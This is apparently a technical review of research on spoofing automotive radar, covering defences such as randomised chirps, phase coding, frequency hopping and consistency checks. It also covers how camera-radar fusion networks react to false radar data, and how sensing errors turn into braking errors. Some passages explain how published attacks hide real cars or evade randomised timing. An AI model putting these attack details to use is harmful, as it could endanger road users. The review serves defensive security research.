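With phase coding, the radar adds a random phase to each chirp. A real echo carries the same added phase as the outgoing chirp, so the two phases cancel in the mixer. A false chirp lacks the added phase, so its phase after mixing changes at random from one chirp to the next. The Fourier transform that measures speed produces a strong peak only when the phase changes steadily. Over 256 chirps, a steady signal's amplitudes add up to a peak with 256² times the power of a single chirp, while a signal with random phases averages only 256 times that power. The false peak is therefore about 256 times weaker than it would be without phase coding.

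Sun and colleagues tested randomised chirps against their own attack. The radar gave each chirp a random phase, while the attacker always sent a phase of zero. The false obstacle became a smear with no distinct peak. In a second version, the radar varied the starting frequency instead, and the attacker failed to produce any meaningful false object. They call the method *challenge-response*, because the random chirp serves as the challenge and a genuine echo as the correct response. But their attacker did not try to work out the random changes, so the test does not show whether the method would stop one who did.

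Ordean and Garcia doubt that random phases would protect much against their attacks. Their false chirps did not need to match the victim's phase, and a radar that measures distance from individual chirps could still register the false object. They expect hiding the chirps' starting frequency, bandwidth and duration to work better. Phase coding has little effect on a real echo if the phase stays constant within each chirp. If the phase changes during the chirp, the delayed echo no longer lines up with the outgoing code, and the radar has to correct for that separately at each distance.

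Frequency hopping divides the sweep into narrower pieces and sends them in random order. *Detection, mitigation and avoidance of mutual interference between automotive radars* (2022), a US patent, describes a radar that does this and uses the same order to reassemble the echoes. Yazar, Demir and Koç (2025), in *Frequency-shifted FMCW method against DRFM spoofing attacks*, instead split each chirp into parts and shift the frequency of each part, to counter attackers who record and repeat the signal. If an attacker's guess is wrong by 200 megahertz, a 15-megahertz filter blocks the false chirp.

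A radar that hops between frequencies can keep its full resolution by putting the pieces of its sweep back in order and aligning their phases. In the example, each quarter of the 600-megahertz sweep resolves only 1 metre, but the four combined resolve 0.25 metres. The radar still loses the end of each echo at every hop, because it returns after the radar has moved to another frequency. For a car 50 metres away and pieces lasting 5 microseconds, the loss is about 7 per cent.

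How often the radar changes its signal matters as much as what it changes. *Frequency modulated continuous wave radar system with interference mitigation*, a Chinese patent, describes a radar that varies the chirp spacing or slope at random once per frame, so two radars are less likely to stay in step by accident. But a deliberate attacker could measure the first few chirps of a frame and imitate the remaining 250 or so. Changing the signal every chirp leaves the attacker only microseconds to react.

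### What MadRadar did against random timing

Hunt and colleagues tested MadRadar against a radar that randomized only the start time of each frame, using a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 microsecond. The chirp slope and spacing stayed fixed. A timing error of 1 microsecond moves a false object by 150 metres, so the attacker could no longer place one accurately.

MadRadar could still hide a real car from a radar that randomized its start times. The team gave MadRadar a statistical test to detect the randomization. It then switched to a much wider blur, covering about 1,000 metres of distance and 200 metres per second of speed. Nearly all the random start times fell within 3 microseconds of the expected time, equivalent to 450 metres either way, so the blur almost always covered the car. The radar failed to detect the car in the same stationary set-up with the 1.5-gigahertz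 prototype.

The paper says that an attacker could easily adapt MadRadar to defences that vary chirp spacing, slope and frame duration. This claim goes beyond the experiment, because random slopes or random gaps between chirps would disrupt the attacker's signal within a frame as well as its starting time. Still, the test shows a weakness of prevention, because a rough prediction may be enough to hide a real car in noise, even though an attacker needs an accurate one to create a convincing fake car.

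The wider blur is also easier to notice. Ordean and Garcia point out that attacks without precise timing inevitably change the noise around the radar, and that the radar could monitor this noise by measuring received signal strength. A simple monitor might miss extra noise spread over a few metres, but should easily detect it over a kilometre. This would show that something was wrong, but not where the hidden car was.

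### Listening during a pause

A radar can also skip a chirp at random and listen during the gap. An echo from 300 metres away returns within 2 microseconds, so echoes of the previous chirp should stop soon after it ends. An attacker who predicts the chirps but doesn't know about the pause still sends a false one, which the radar can recognise as false because it sent no chirp at that time.

Skipping five chirps in a frame of 256 removes only about 2 per cent of the signal, although the gaps slightly disturb the speed measurement. The receiver must keep its internal sweep running while the transmitter is off, or it will not recognize a false chirp. Other cars' radars can also cause false alarms, but their chirps rarely match the radar's own in both slope and timing. A matching signal in several pauses would therefore be much better evidence of an attack than a single burst.

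Pausing the radar's transmissions does not protect it from a spoofer that reflects its signal. Vennam and colleagues explain that when the radar stops transmitting, mmSpoof has nothing to reflect, so it sends no signal either. Phase coding and frequency hopping also fail, because the reflected chirp has the right phase and frequencies. Vennam and colleagues built mmSpoof partly to get round such defences.

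*Automotive FMCW radar spoofing device based on a low-cost backscatter tag* (Lazaro, Porcel and colleagues, 2022) describes a spoofing device that uses a simple, cheap reflecting tag. According to Vennam and colleagues, many cheap tags switch the reflection on and off, which creates a row of evenly spaced false objects that a radar could easily recognize. The mixers in mmSpoof avoid this.

### Catching an attacker who reflects the signal

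A reflecting attacker changes only the chirp's frequency, so a radar can look for that shift. One way is to change the chirp's slope, which makes a false car jump to a different distance while a real car stays where it was. A shift of 2 megahertz adds or subtracts 10 metres when the slope is 30 megahertz per microsecond, but only 7.5 metres when the slope is 40.

Vennam and colleagues accept that changing the slope for every chirp would defeat mmSpoof, because its estimates would always be out of date, but they warn that this would make the radar's processing much more complicated. In *Toward Spoofing-Resilient and Communication-Integrated MmWave Radar Sensing*, Qian and Pathak (2025) are less confident about random slopes, because an attacker who could measure each chirp in real time might adjust the shift to match.

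Using different slopes also makes the radar worse at measuring speed, because it cannot simply combine all the chirps. If two slopes alternate, chirps with the same slope are twice as far apart, which halves the highest speed the radar can measure without ambiguity, from 49 to about 24 metres per second in the earlier example. Sending all the chirps with one slope before those with the other preserves that limit, but makes it harder to separate objects with similar speeds.

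Qian and Pathak designed a system called SCR to avoid this trade-off. It keeps every chirp the same and varies the gaps between half of them. If an attacker adds the 2-megahertz shift, lengthening a gap by a quarter of a microsecond changes the phase of the reflected signal by an extra half-turn. For a real car moving at 10 metres per second, the change is only about a thousandth of a turn, and the radar can correct for it because it knows the gaps. SCR computes the speeds twice, once from the evenly spaced chirps and once from the others. Real cars appear in both results and false ones only in the first.

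This check detects only fairly large frequency shifts. An attacker who wants to change only the measured speed uses a much smaller shift, so SCR has a second check, which compares the lower and upper halves of each chirp. A real object's motion changes the frequency slightly more at higher radio frequencies, while the attacker's shift is the same throughout the chirp. For an object moving at 1 metre per second, the motion changes the frequency by 527 hertz, and the two halves differ by only about 13 hertz. With 512 chirps, the usual calculation cannot separate frequencies less than about 20 hertz apart, so SCR has to search in finer steps.

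The team tested SCR indoors and in a car park, using a commercial 77-gigahertz radar and a reflecting device they had built. The distance check worked almost perfectly once the attacker's shift reached 200 kilohertz, which changes an object's apparent distance by just 0.45 metres at the settings used. The speed check could detect false changes of about 1 metre per second when nothing was moving, but movement raised that minimum. It could also miss certain larger shifts, and the team suggests changing the chirp timing in other frames to catch them.

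These results are more persuasive than a simulation because they come from a commercial radar at the right frequency, but the attack was weak. The radar could not detect the reflected signal beyond 15 metres, whereas mmSpoof worked at 100 metres against a 24-gigahertz radar. In the driving test, the car travelled at no more than about 24 kilometres per hour, and its radar first detected the device at about 10 metres. SCR should also work on stronger signals, since it became reliable once the signal was about twice as strong as the noise, but nobody has shown this at highway distances.

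SCR's main drawback is its processing time. Standard processing took 6.5 milliseconds per frame, while SCR took 604.9, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 17 metres. The speed check takes 545.7 milliseconds and the distance check 56.8, so a radar could run the distance check more often than the speed check. The prototype's software ran in MATLAB, a research programming environment, and dedicated hardware would presumably be much faster.

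SCR also examines only peaks that pass the detection threshold, so it would miss a blur that hides a real car without creating a peak. An attacker could instead delay the reflected signal rather than shift its frequency, since a delay looks like ordinary travel time, but Qian and Pathak consider this extremely difficult with car radar. Delaying the signal could only make the reflecting device look farther away, so it would be a poor way to make a car brake for a seemingly close obstacle.

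### Traces of the attacker's hardware

Sun and colleagues tried a different kind of detection, which leaves the radar's signal unchanged. They trained a classifier on statistical features of the strength and phase of 3,000 genuine received signals, so that it would flag anything unusual. It detected spoofing with 98.9 per cent accuracy in a test on 3,000 signals.

All the test signals were spoofed, however, so the figure doesn't show how often the classifier would raise a false alarm. Even a 1 per cent error rate on genuine chirps would produce, on average, more than one false alarm per frame of 128 chirps. The method might be useful against reflection, because amplifiers and mixers also change the signal, but the classifier would have to tell those changes apart from normal differences in traffic, weather and surroundings. Calatrava and colleagues describe a related clue in military jamming,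 where digital recorders leave small phase errors in the replayed signal.

A possible defence is a more detailed radar that measures an object's shape. Vennam and colleagues acknowledge that a high-resolution imaging radar with advanced perception software might distinguish mmSpoof's false detections from a real vehicle, but they still expect the attack to degrade the radar's performance.

### The designs of 2026

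*AttackDeceiver*, published in January 2026, describes a defence against attackers who can adapt. The radar interleaves chirps with different phase shifts to create two virtual channels, each of which estimates distance and speed independently. It then compares the estimates to detect a false object and reduce its effect. The waveform also traps attackers who try to follow it by making the false object's speed fluctuate unrealistically, so the object is easier to reject.

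In experiments, a prototype built from off-the-shelf radar kits detected more than 97.9 per cent of false targets. It also improved the strength of the wanted signal relative to interference and noise by more than 13.46 decibels, or about 22 times. The second result matters because most of the other designs do not try to recover the true scene. The detection figure measures *recall*, the share of false targets that the system catches. It does not measure how many real cars the system would wrongly reject. This matters because a car that ignored a real obstacle could be in more danger than one that braked for a false one.

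AttackDeceiver's performance against a purely reflecting attacker is harder to judge. The reflected chirps would carry the right phase shifts, so the system would have to rely on the attacker's frequency shift producing different readings in the two channels. Dividing the chirps between channels might also reduce the range of speeds the radar can measure, as alternating slopes do, unless the processing recombines them.

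*Mitigating Cybersecurity Attacks on Automotive Radar Systems* (Kahlert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes modulating the radar signal with a random sequence so that the receiver can reject signals without it. The method was tested in extensive simulations and is presented as a way to reject interference, so it has no detection rate to compare with AttackDeceiver's. It should work against an attacker who cannot predict the sequence, but a reflected signal would already contain the sequence, so the design would need a further check to reject it.

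Kahlert and colleagues also say that research has so far overlooked deliberate, targeted interference. That seems too strong, because Sun and colleagues tested challenge-response in 2020. The claim better describes the much larger body of work on accidental interference.

### Why ordinary interference repair can fail

Radars usually deal with accidental interference by blanking out the short burst that another radar's chirp leaves in the beat signal. If the slopes of the two chirps differ by 30 megahertz per microsecond, the burst lasts about 1 microsecond, and blanking it removes only 5 per cent of a 20-microsecond chirp.

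MadRadar's hiding attack uses a chirp slope that almost matches the victim's. If the slopes differ by 0.1 per cent, the beat frequency drifts by only 0.6 megahertz over the whole chirp, which is enough to blur the signal across 3 metres. The interference lasts for the entire chirp, so there is no short burst to find, and blanking it would also remove the real echoes. Hunt and colleagues say this makes the usual repair methods ineffective.

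Avoidance has a similar problem. A radar can escape interference from another ordinary radar by moving to a quieter frequency, but an attacker can listen for the new frequency and follow it. A random hopping pattern designed to reduce accidental interference may also help against attackers, but only if the radar changes frequency faster than they can react.

### Use in production radars

There is little public evidence that cars on the road use these defences. Hunt and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no commercially available millimetre-wave radar supported small random changes to chirp spacing, slope and frame duration in each frame. But Qian and Pathak used a commercial Texas Instruments radar that let them set a different gap before each chirp, in steps of 0.01 microseconds. They did find that commercial radars cannot change the slope within a chirp.

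At least some existing chips can therefore produce one of the more useful random signals, although a car's radar would also need software to generate the pattern and check the echoes. The two patents show that companies have considered random chirps, but both address accidental interference, and neither is evidence of a product. The chipmaker Analog Devices took a similar view in *Automotive Radar Sensors and Congested Radio Spectrum*. It thought that existing avoidance techniques "might be adequate for today" but that radars would need more resilient methods as they became more common.

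## How camera-radar fusion responds to false radar data

A false echo that passes the radar's own checks reaches the perception software as a few extra, missing or misplaced points. The software combines the radar points with camera images, usually in a neural network, to produce a list of objects, which the false data may or may not change. In the broadest test so far, false radar data did much less damage than a blurred camera image. However, other tests on one of the same networks found larger effects, and the broad test left out the most worrying attack, a single convincing false car.

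### Early, middle and late fusion

Fusion designs differ in how far the software processes each sensor's data before combining it. *Early fusion* combines raw or nearly raw data, for instance by adding radar distances to an image as an extra channel beside red, green and blue. One network can then learn from both sensors, but Khan and colleagues note that this requires a lot of computation and precise calibration.

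*Late fusion* runs a separate detector on each sensor and merges the lists of detected objects. Typically, two bounding boxes count as the same object if they overlap by more than a set fraction. *Middle fusion* turns each sensor's data into numerical features, merges them, and then detects objects. Most recent camera-radar networks use middle fusion, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

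The fusion method affects how easily a car can notice a false object. With late fusion, a vehicle that appears on the radar's object list but not on the camera's is an explicit conflict, and engineers can write a rule for it. With middle fusion, the same conflict is spread across thousands of feature values, and the outcome depends on the network's training.

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes a further design, cascaded fusion, in which one sensor's detections mark out regions of interest and the network uses the other sensors' data only inside those regions. *CenterFusion* (2020) presents a network of roughly this kind. The network first finds objects in the image and estimates where each one is. It then draws a *frustum*, a wedge of space that widens with distance from the camera, around each object and matches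 the radar points inside it to that object. Because the radar measures height poorly, the network stretches each point into a vertical pillar before matching.

A fake car in the radar data on an empty road would probably have no effect on such a network, because the camera would detect no object to match it with. The network could still accept a false distance for a real car if the radar point stayed inside the wedge. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, calls CenterFusion effective but dependent on the image.

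Matching radar points to objects in the camera image is imprecise even without an attacker. According to *Radar-Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a review of fusion designs, the radar's coarse angles and small calibration errors can put a radar point beside its object in the image. At 50 metres, an error of 2 degrees is nearly the width of a car. Designers have to tolerate mismatches of that size, so an attacker's false data doesn't have to line up exactly with the image.

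### How one network places and weights radar points

Most of the tests below include Camera Radar Net (CRN), which Kim, Shin and colleagues designed for middle fusion (*CRN*, 2023). It builds a bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground around the car as seen from above. An image shows an object's direction but not its distance, so the network must determine where on the grid each part of the image belongs.

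CRN uses two sources for this. From the image alone, it estimates a depth distribution D, which divides a probability of 1 among the possible distances for each pixel. From the radar, it computes an occupancy O, a value between 0 and 1 for each direction and distance that indicates how likely something is to be there. It then combines both with the image features C:

F = Conv[C ⊗ D ; C ⊗ O]

The symbol ⊗ means that the network copies the image features to every distance and scales each copy by the value of D or O there. The semicolon means that the network places the two results side by side, and Conv is a learned layer that merges them. If the image shows a car and D spreads its features between 35 and 50 metres, a radar point at 42 metres adds a sharp copy of those features at that distance.

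This suggests that it should be easier to make the system misplace a real car than detect one that isn't there. A false distance for a real car copies that car's features to the wrong place, while a false point over empty road copies only the features of empty road, which do not look like a car.

Kim and colleagues used *mean average precision* to measure how much the radar helps at this step. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the network finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. The network scored 0.332 with the image's depth estimates alone, 0.243 with radar alone, and 0.448 with both.

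The radar also has its own feature map, and a second step merges it with the camera's. For each cell of the grid, at location p, the network computes (in simplified form)

output = Σ_m Σ_k A_mk W_m x_m(p + Δp_mk)

Here m is the sensor, x_m is its feature map, and W_m is a learned matrix. The network samples each map at several nearby points k, with offsets Δp_mk from the cell, and gives each sample a weight A_mk. It computes the offsets and weights separately for each cell, so it can rely mainly on radar in one place and on the camera in another. The offsets let it use a radar feature that is slightly out of position.

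The weights come from training on ordinary driving data, which contains plenty of radar clutter. The network can therefore learn to give isolated or erratic points a low weight, but nothing comparable in the data trains it to reject false points that look like a vehicle.

### Five networks with one sensor corrupted

Zhou and colleagues tested five networks on nuScenes, a public collection of synchronised camera, radar and lidar recordings from real streets. CRN and RADIANT detect objects. The other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN, estimate the distance to each point in the image.

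The team corrupted only one sensor at a time. Its eight camera attacks were three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar attacks changed the measured distances, added ghost points, or removed real ones. All were black-box attacks that aimed to reduce the networks' overall accuracy, not to cause a particular mistake.

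The table compares the strongest vertical motion blur with the strongest version of each radar attack. It gives the change in mean average precision for the two detectors, where lower is worse, and the change in mean distance error for the other three, where higher is worse.

| Network | Vertical blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 50% more points, all ghosts | 70% of points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
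| CRN | −25% | −8% | −7% | −3% |
| RADIANT | −25% | −4% | −2% | −3% |
| RC-PDA | +116% or +175% | +21% | +2% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | +412% | +13% | +2% | +3% |
| DORN | +333% | +17% | +1% | +2% |

CRN's score fell from 0.473 to 0.354 under the blur, and from 0.575 to 0.530 with the false radar distances. Cam&mmWave's mean error rose from 2.04 to 10.42 metres under the blur, but only to 2.31 metres with the false radar distances. RC-PDA has two blur figures because Zhou and colleagues list two sets of camera results for it.

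Moderate blur was often nearly as harmful as strong blur. Even the weakest vertical blur raised Cam&mmWave's error by 251 per cent, and the middle setting by 392 per cent.

The camera attacks changed only the front camera's images, although CRN uses six cameras. Under five different kinds of strong blur, CRN's score levelled off at 0.353 or 0.354. At that level of blur, the network was probably getting almost no information from the front image, and most of the remaining score came from the other five cameras. Intact radar data from in front of the car did not make up for the loss.

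Most of the networks started from different scores in the camera and radar experiments, so only the relative changes are comparable. CRN started the radar experiment at 0.575, the score Kim and colleagues published for a large version of the network, but its starting score in the camera experiment was closer to that of a smaller version. Zhou and colleagues may therefore have tested two different versions of CRN. Cam&mmWave started from the same error in both experiments, so its results are the most directly comparable, and they show the largest gap between camera and radar.

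The attacks also have no common scale of strength. There is no basis for equating an 80-pixel blur with a 200 per cent distance error, and Zhou and colleagues warn against comparing strengths across different attacks. Their result supports only the narrower conclusion that these networks lose a lot of accuracy when the camera image degrades and rather little under the radar errors in the test.

### Why the false points had little effect

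Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that these networks are mainly camera systems, with some help from radar. An image covers the whole scene in detail, while radar supplies only scattered points. In nuScenes, radar provides about 180 times fewer points than lidar, according to Kim and colleagues. The networks also filter the radar data. Many detectors find objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match one. The distance-estimating networks may use only points they can confidently link to part of the image. The remaining points can still get a low weight.

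The distance-estimating networks were more sensitive to false radar distances than the detectors were because they use those distances directly in their output. A detector relies mainly on the image for much of its output, such as the type of object.

Discarding unmatched points cannot fully explain CRN's results, because CRN builds a radar feature map without first needing the camera to detect an object. The explanation also conflicts with an earlier test in which Kim and colleagues removed all radar data and CRN's score for cars fell from 0.688 to 0.438, a loss of 36 per cent. If CRN had simply discarded every point with a 200 per cent distance error, its loss should have been closer to 36 per cent than to the 8 per cent observed.

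Differences between the two tests may explain some of this, since Kim and colleagues used a single frame and scored only cars. The corrupted points may also have remained useful, because an error in distance leaves the direction and speed readings intact, and the network can still use these to detect an object.

### Tests that found more damage

Much smaller errors can hurt CRN more. *RCBEVDet++* (2024) reports a test that moved each radar point at random by up to 1 metre along each horizontal axis. CRN's score fell from 0.490 to 0.439, or about 10 per cent, a larger drop than Zhou and colleagues got from a 200 per cent error. A point that moves a metre still matches its object and shifts the estimate, while a point that moves 40 metres may not match any object. An attacker might therefore mislead a fusion network more with a modest error than with a large one.

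A competing network, RCBEVDet, lost only about 4 per cent in the same test, from 0.453 to 0.437. The paper attributes this to RCBEVDet aligning the camera and radar features before it merges them. CRN mixes the features first and then works out the alignment from the mixture, which already contains the mismatch.

In *RobuRCDet*, Yue, Lin and colleagues (2025) found still larger effects. They added several forms of simulated radar noise to nuScenes and tested CRN at two levels of each. Without noise, CRN scored 0.449 or 0.490, depending on the version.

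| Corruption | CRN's score |
|---|---|
| False points added | 0.390 and 0.360 |
| Speed and echo strength altered | 0.354 and 0.321 |
| Real points removed | 0.419 and 0.396 |
| Simulated night | 0.314 |
| Simulated rain | 0.312 |
| Simulated fog | 0.377 |

In this test, radar noise could do about as much harm as simulated darkness or rain. The worst result came from false speeds and echo strengths, with every point left in its true position. Yue and colleagues consider such errors less common in ordinary driving than the other kinds of noise, but an attacker can produce them deliberately. In an outdoor experiment, Vennam and colleagues changed a radar's speed reading without changing its distance reading. Zhou and colleagues did not test false speeds.

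The closest study to a real attack is a City University of New York thesis, *Radar Spoofing Attacks and Their Impact on Sensor Fusion-Based Perception* (Bara, 2026). Bara simulated an attacker who reflects the radar's signal with an engineered array. The simulation altered distance and speed within physically plausible limits and kept the radar data consistent with the camera's. Bara describes CenterFusion and CRN as "highly susceptible". In the simulation, they put detection boxes in the wrong place and missed some real objects.

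Zhou and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, using the same dataset and, in part, the same network. The most likely reason is that the attacks were designed differently. Bara's false readings would pass the filters that, according to Zhou and colleagues, removed most of their own. Both studies simulated attacks on recorded data, so neither shows that an attacker on a road could reliably produce such readings.

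### Why a small drop in score can hide a dangerous error

Zhou and colleagues set the size of their radar attacks as a percentage of points. A spoofer who wants a car to brake would instead create a few points in the car's lane, close together and moving consistently. If a radar frame has 300 points and a false car needs 8, the spoofer adds less than 3 per cent. When Zhou and colleagues added 10 per cent, CRN's score rose slightly, from 0.575 to 0.582, which is presumably noise. Noise of that size could easily hide a false car's effect on the score.

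The score also averages over the whole nuScenes test set, which has about 6,000 labelled frames, two for each second of driving. A false car that lasts two seconds appears in only four of them, so it would barely change the overall score, even if it made the self-driving car brake hard on a motorway.

The usual nuScenes measure of position error has a similar problem, because it averages only over detections within 2 metres of the real object. If the network places a car 10 metres too far away, that detection is left out of the average and counts as one missed car and one false one. With the radar distances wrong by 200 per cent, CRN's average position error rose only from 0.416 to 0.453 metres, but that average would exclude any errors that large.

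A better test would insert one coherent vehicle into the path of the test car, or remove one, and count how often the network's output changed. It would also record how far away the object was and how long the error lasted, since both affect whether the car brakes.

### Darkness, fog and better radars

False radar data should matter more when the camera works badly. In Kim and colleagues' test, CRN scored 0.551 by day and a comparable camera-only network scored 0.393. At night, the scores were 0.304 and 0.168. CRN's lead was therefore about 29 per cent of its own score by day and 45 per cent at night. Zhou and colleagues never corrupted both sensors at once, so their results do not cover an attacker who spoofs the radar in fog, when the camera also works badly.

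Without any camera data, CRN still makes poor use of radar. Its score for cars was 0.128, while a network that used only radar scored 0.306. Spoofing might have little effect on CRN in that state because the network would be detecting very little.

Designers are trying to make fusion networks less dependent on the camera, which could make radar spoofing more effective. *RadSegNet* (2022) reports that networks which fuse features object by object can lose more than half their performance when the camera is unreliable. It proposes extracting the camera information separately, so that the radar data remains useful. A network that can detect a car in fog by radar alone can presumably also mistake a spoofed radar signal for a car.

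Newer *4D radars* measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. *RCBEVDet* (2024) gives results both for 4D radar and for the radars in the nuScenes dataset, which do not measure height reliably. On nuScenes, a radar-only network scored 0.049, against 0.550 for RCBEVDet with camera and radar. On a Dutch dataset with 4D radar, a radar-only network scored 0.460 and RCBEVDet 0.500. Radar alone therefore reached 9 per cent of the fused score on nuScenes and 92 per cent on the Dutch dataset, though the two datasets have different scoring rules.

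A fusion network trained on 4D radar data would probably learn to give radar more weight. Zhou and colleagues, Yue and colleagues, and Bara all used nuScenes, which has no 4D radar data, so their results may not apply to cars with 4D radar. Zhou and colleagues' reassuring results are the least likely to apply.

### Fusion as protection and as a target

Fusion may work as a defence because an attacker who deceives one sensor still has to deal with the others. Zhou and colleagues' radar results support this, since the intact camera preserved most of the accuracy. Kim and colleagues' results with missing sensors also support it.

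This protection depends on which sensor the network relies on. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) examined cars that combine cameras with lidar and found that the fusion relied heavily on lidar, so attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, while attacks on the lidar were especially harmful. In *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2023), Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked camera-lidar networks through the camera alone, and they argue that fusion is only as secure as its most vulnerable sensor.

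These findings are compatible if each network relies mainly on one sensor, and that sensor differs between designs. In that case, the camera-radar networks that Zhou and colleagues tested resist radar spoofing mainly because they rely more on the camera. That reliance also made them fragile when the camera image degraded.

An attacker can also target the fusion itself. Khan and colleagues argue that the rules for reconciling sensors become a new point of failure that researchers have neglected. Only a few of the attack studies they reviewed examined fusion. In their simulation, coordinated false signals to a camera and a lidar caused the system to detect false objects with high confidence, because each sensor appeared to confirm the other.

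Zhu and colleagues similarly used two small passive objects to hide a car from all three main sensors (camera, lidar and radar) at once. The car stayed hidden as a real test vehicle approached it from behind. The objects reflected part of the radar signal away from the receiver, so the hidden car's echo fell below the detection threshold.

Zhu and colleagues gave their attacker big advantages, including full knowledge of the fusion system and a free choice of road, weather and target car. They defend the first assumption by pointing out that some driving software is open source and that an attacker could buy the same model of car and study it. The experiment shows that an attack on all three sensors can succeed under favourable conditions, but not how often one would work against an unfamiliar car.

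Camera-radar fusion seems to make the simplest radar attacks less effective, but it gives much less protection against an attacker who can make the camera and radar data match.

### Training on corrupted data

*Adversarial training* adds deliberately corrupted examples to a network's training data. In the strict sense of the term, the trainer optimises these examples to fool that particular network. Zhou and colleagues note that the method takes a lot of computing and that a network trained this way can still fail against a new kind of attack. They did not test it on camera-radar networks.

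Yue and colleagues tested a milder version with random noise. They trained their network, RobuRCDet, on four parts clean data to one part noisy data, and its accuracy on noisy radar data improved. Its score on clean data was 0.449, slightly below the 0.455 reported in the main results for the version trained without noise. However, random noise is a weak substitute for an attacker, because the network learns to ignore scattered errors, which a spoofer would try to avoid.

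Another method removes a sensor at random during training, so that the network learns to work without it. RCBEVDet, trained this way, saw its score for detecting cars fall from 0.725 to 0.621 when the radar was removed. CRN had similar training but fell to 0.438, so the network's design matters too. With this training, switching off a suspect radar does much less harm to detection, but the car is no better at noticing false data.

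### Weighting sensors by reliability

RobuRCDet also weights each sensor according to the conditions. It estimates a camera confidence M between 0 and 1 from the image features, then multiplies the camera features by M and the radar features by 1 − M. In real night scenes, it scored 0.282 compared with CRN's 0.252, and in rain it scored 0.492 compared with 0.473. Adding only the weighting step to CRN raised its score by 0.007 in each case, so most of the improvement came from other differences between the two models.

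This kind of weighting could help a spoofer because it sets the radar's weight entirely by image quality, without checking the radar data. In the dark, the network would give more weight to the radar data even if it was false.

RobuRCDet's other main component spreads each radar point's speed and echo strength over neighbouring cells, so that points close together reinforce one another and isolated points fade. With both components, the score on data with corrupted radar and camera signals rose from 0.239 to 0.301, still about a third below its score on clean data. The method relies on false points being sparse and real objects producing clusters, so a tight cluster of spoofed points would probably be reinforced in the same way as points from a real car.

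### Checking one sensor against another

A consistency check compares what the sensors report before the software relies on either. Zhou and colleagues suggest one for distance:

e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r + ε)

Here d_c and d_r are the distances measured by the camera and the radar, σ_c and σ_r are their uncertainties, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the camera measures a car's distance as 40 ± 4 metres and a spoofed radar measures it as 25 ± 0.5 metres, the disagreement is 15 / 4.5, or about 3.3, which should raise an alarm. If the spoofed distance differs from the camera's by only 3 metres, the result is about 0.7, well within normal error. The less precise sensor, which for distance is the camera, limits how small a discrepancy the check can detect.

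Zhou and colleagues proposed this check and a scheme for reweighting the sensors but did not test them. *What Would Trojans Do?* tested a defense for camera-lidar fusion that combined a monitor for mismatches between the sensors with a form of late fusion that compares tracked objects. The combination significantly reduced the attacks' success rate.

Camera-radar checks face an extra difficulty because the sensors often disagree even without an attack. A real car in fog and a false car on a clear road can both appear on the radar but not in the camera image. Rejecting every radar object that the camera doesn't confirm would remove much of the benefit of having radar, but the software would accept spoofed objects if it never required confirmation. It must therefore determine whether the camera should have been able to see the object, given the visibility, the distance and anything in the way.

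Even a clear disagreement between sensors does not show which one is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from previous frames and the car's own movement, then checking which sensor's data differs more from the prediction. This should catch a false car that appears suddenly at close range. It would be less useful against one that starts far away and approaches at a steady speed, because after a few frames the prediction would include the false car too. The false objects in Hunt and colleagues' experiments approached in this way.

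## How a sensing error becomes a driving or flight error

A false object in a car's perception data causes harm only if the car brakes, swerves or speeds up because of it, and a missing object causes harm only if the car doesn't detect it again in time to stop. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the wrong output affects later components and causes the whole system to fail.

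Attacks that often fool a detector can still cause no driving errors. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied printed patterns that make camera software overlook stop signs. The best of them had a 71 per cent success rate against the detector. Yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, because the patterns failed at distances where the car still had room to stop. At 30 miles per hour it needed about 15 metres to brake, and under one attack the detector still found the sign in 90 per cent of frames at 15 to 20 metres. When the team redesigned the attacks around the sign's apparent size and the car's braking distance, violations rose by about 70 percentage points. The original attacks therefore failed partly because they were poorly designed, so carmakers cannot rely on such attacks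 failing.

### Following an error through the software

Zhang and colleagues draw each attack in their survey as a graph. The graph starts with a physical action, such as sending a false radar signal, passes through errors in individual software components, and ends in a physical result, such as hard braking. Each link has a condition that the error must meet to spread to the next step.

| Attribute | Low | Medium | High |
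|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker does not control the error | The error has a target but considerable uncertainty | The attacker controls the error reliably |
| Continuity | It lasts one frame | It affects several frames, but not consistently | It appears in every frame |
| Intensity | It looks like an ordinary fault | It is noticeable but has limited effect | It far exceeds ordinary faults |

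A fourth attribute is the distance between the error and the vehicle. A close error requires an immediate response, one at medium distance will matter soon, and a far one has no direct effect. Under the survey's rules, only a close error can cause braking or a collision. An attack that works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames gets at most a medium rating for continuity.

These ratings are expert judgements and give no probabilities. Two people drew each graph separately and then resolved the differences between their versions. When 15 security researchers checked graphs of papers they knew well, at least 90 per cent rated them correct or largely correct on each measure, but only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty.

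### From a false car to unnecessary braking

Suppose an attacker's signal makes a radar report a slow car 40 metres ahead. The false echo gets through *detection* only if it exceeds the radar's threshold and has a plausible distance and speed. Randomly varying the chirps can stop it at this stage.

At *fusion*, the survey's graphs for radar spoofing and for hiding an object from radar both require that the system rely on radar alone. The graph for lidar spoofing requires only that lidar dominate the fused result. The radar graphs therefore apply much better to a car whose emergency braking uses only radar than to a robotaxi with cameras and lidar. They do not show that a radar attack would fail against the robotaxi, since researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localization against a system with fusion.

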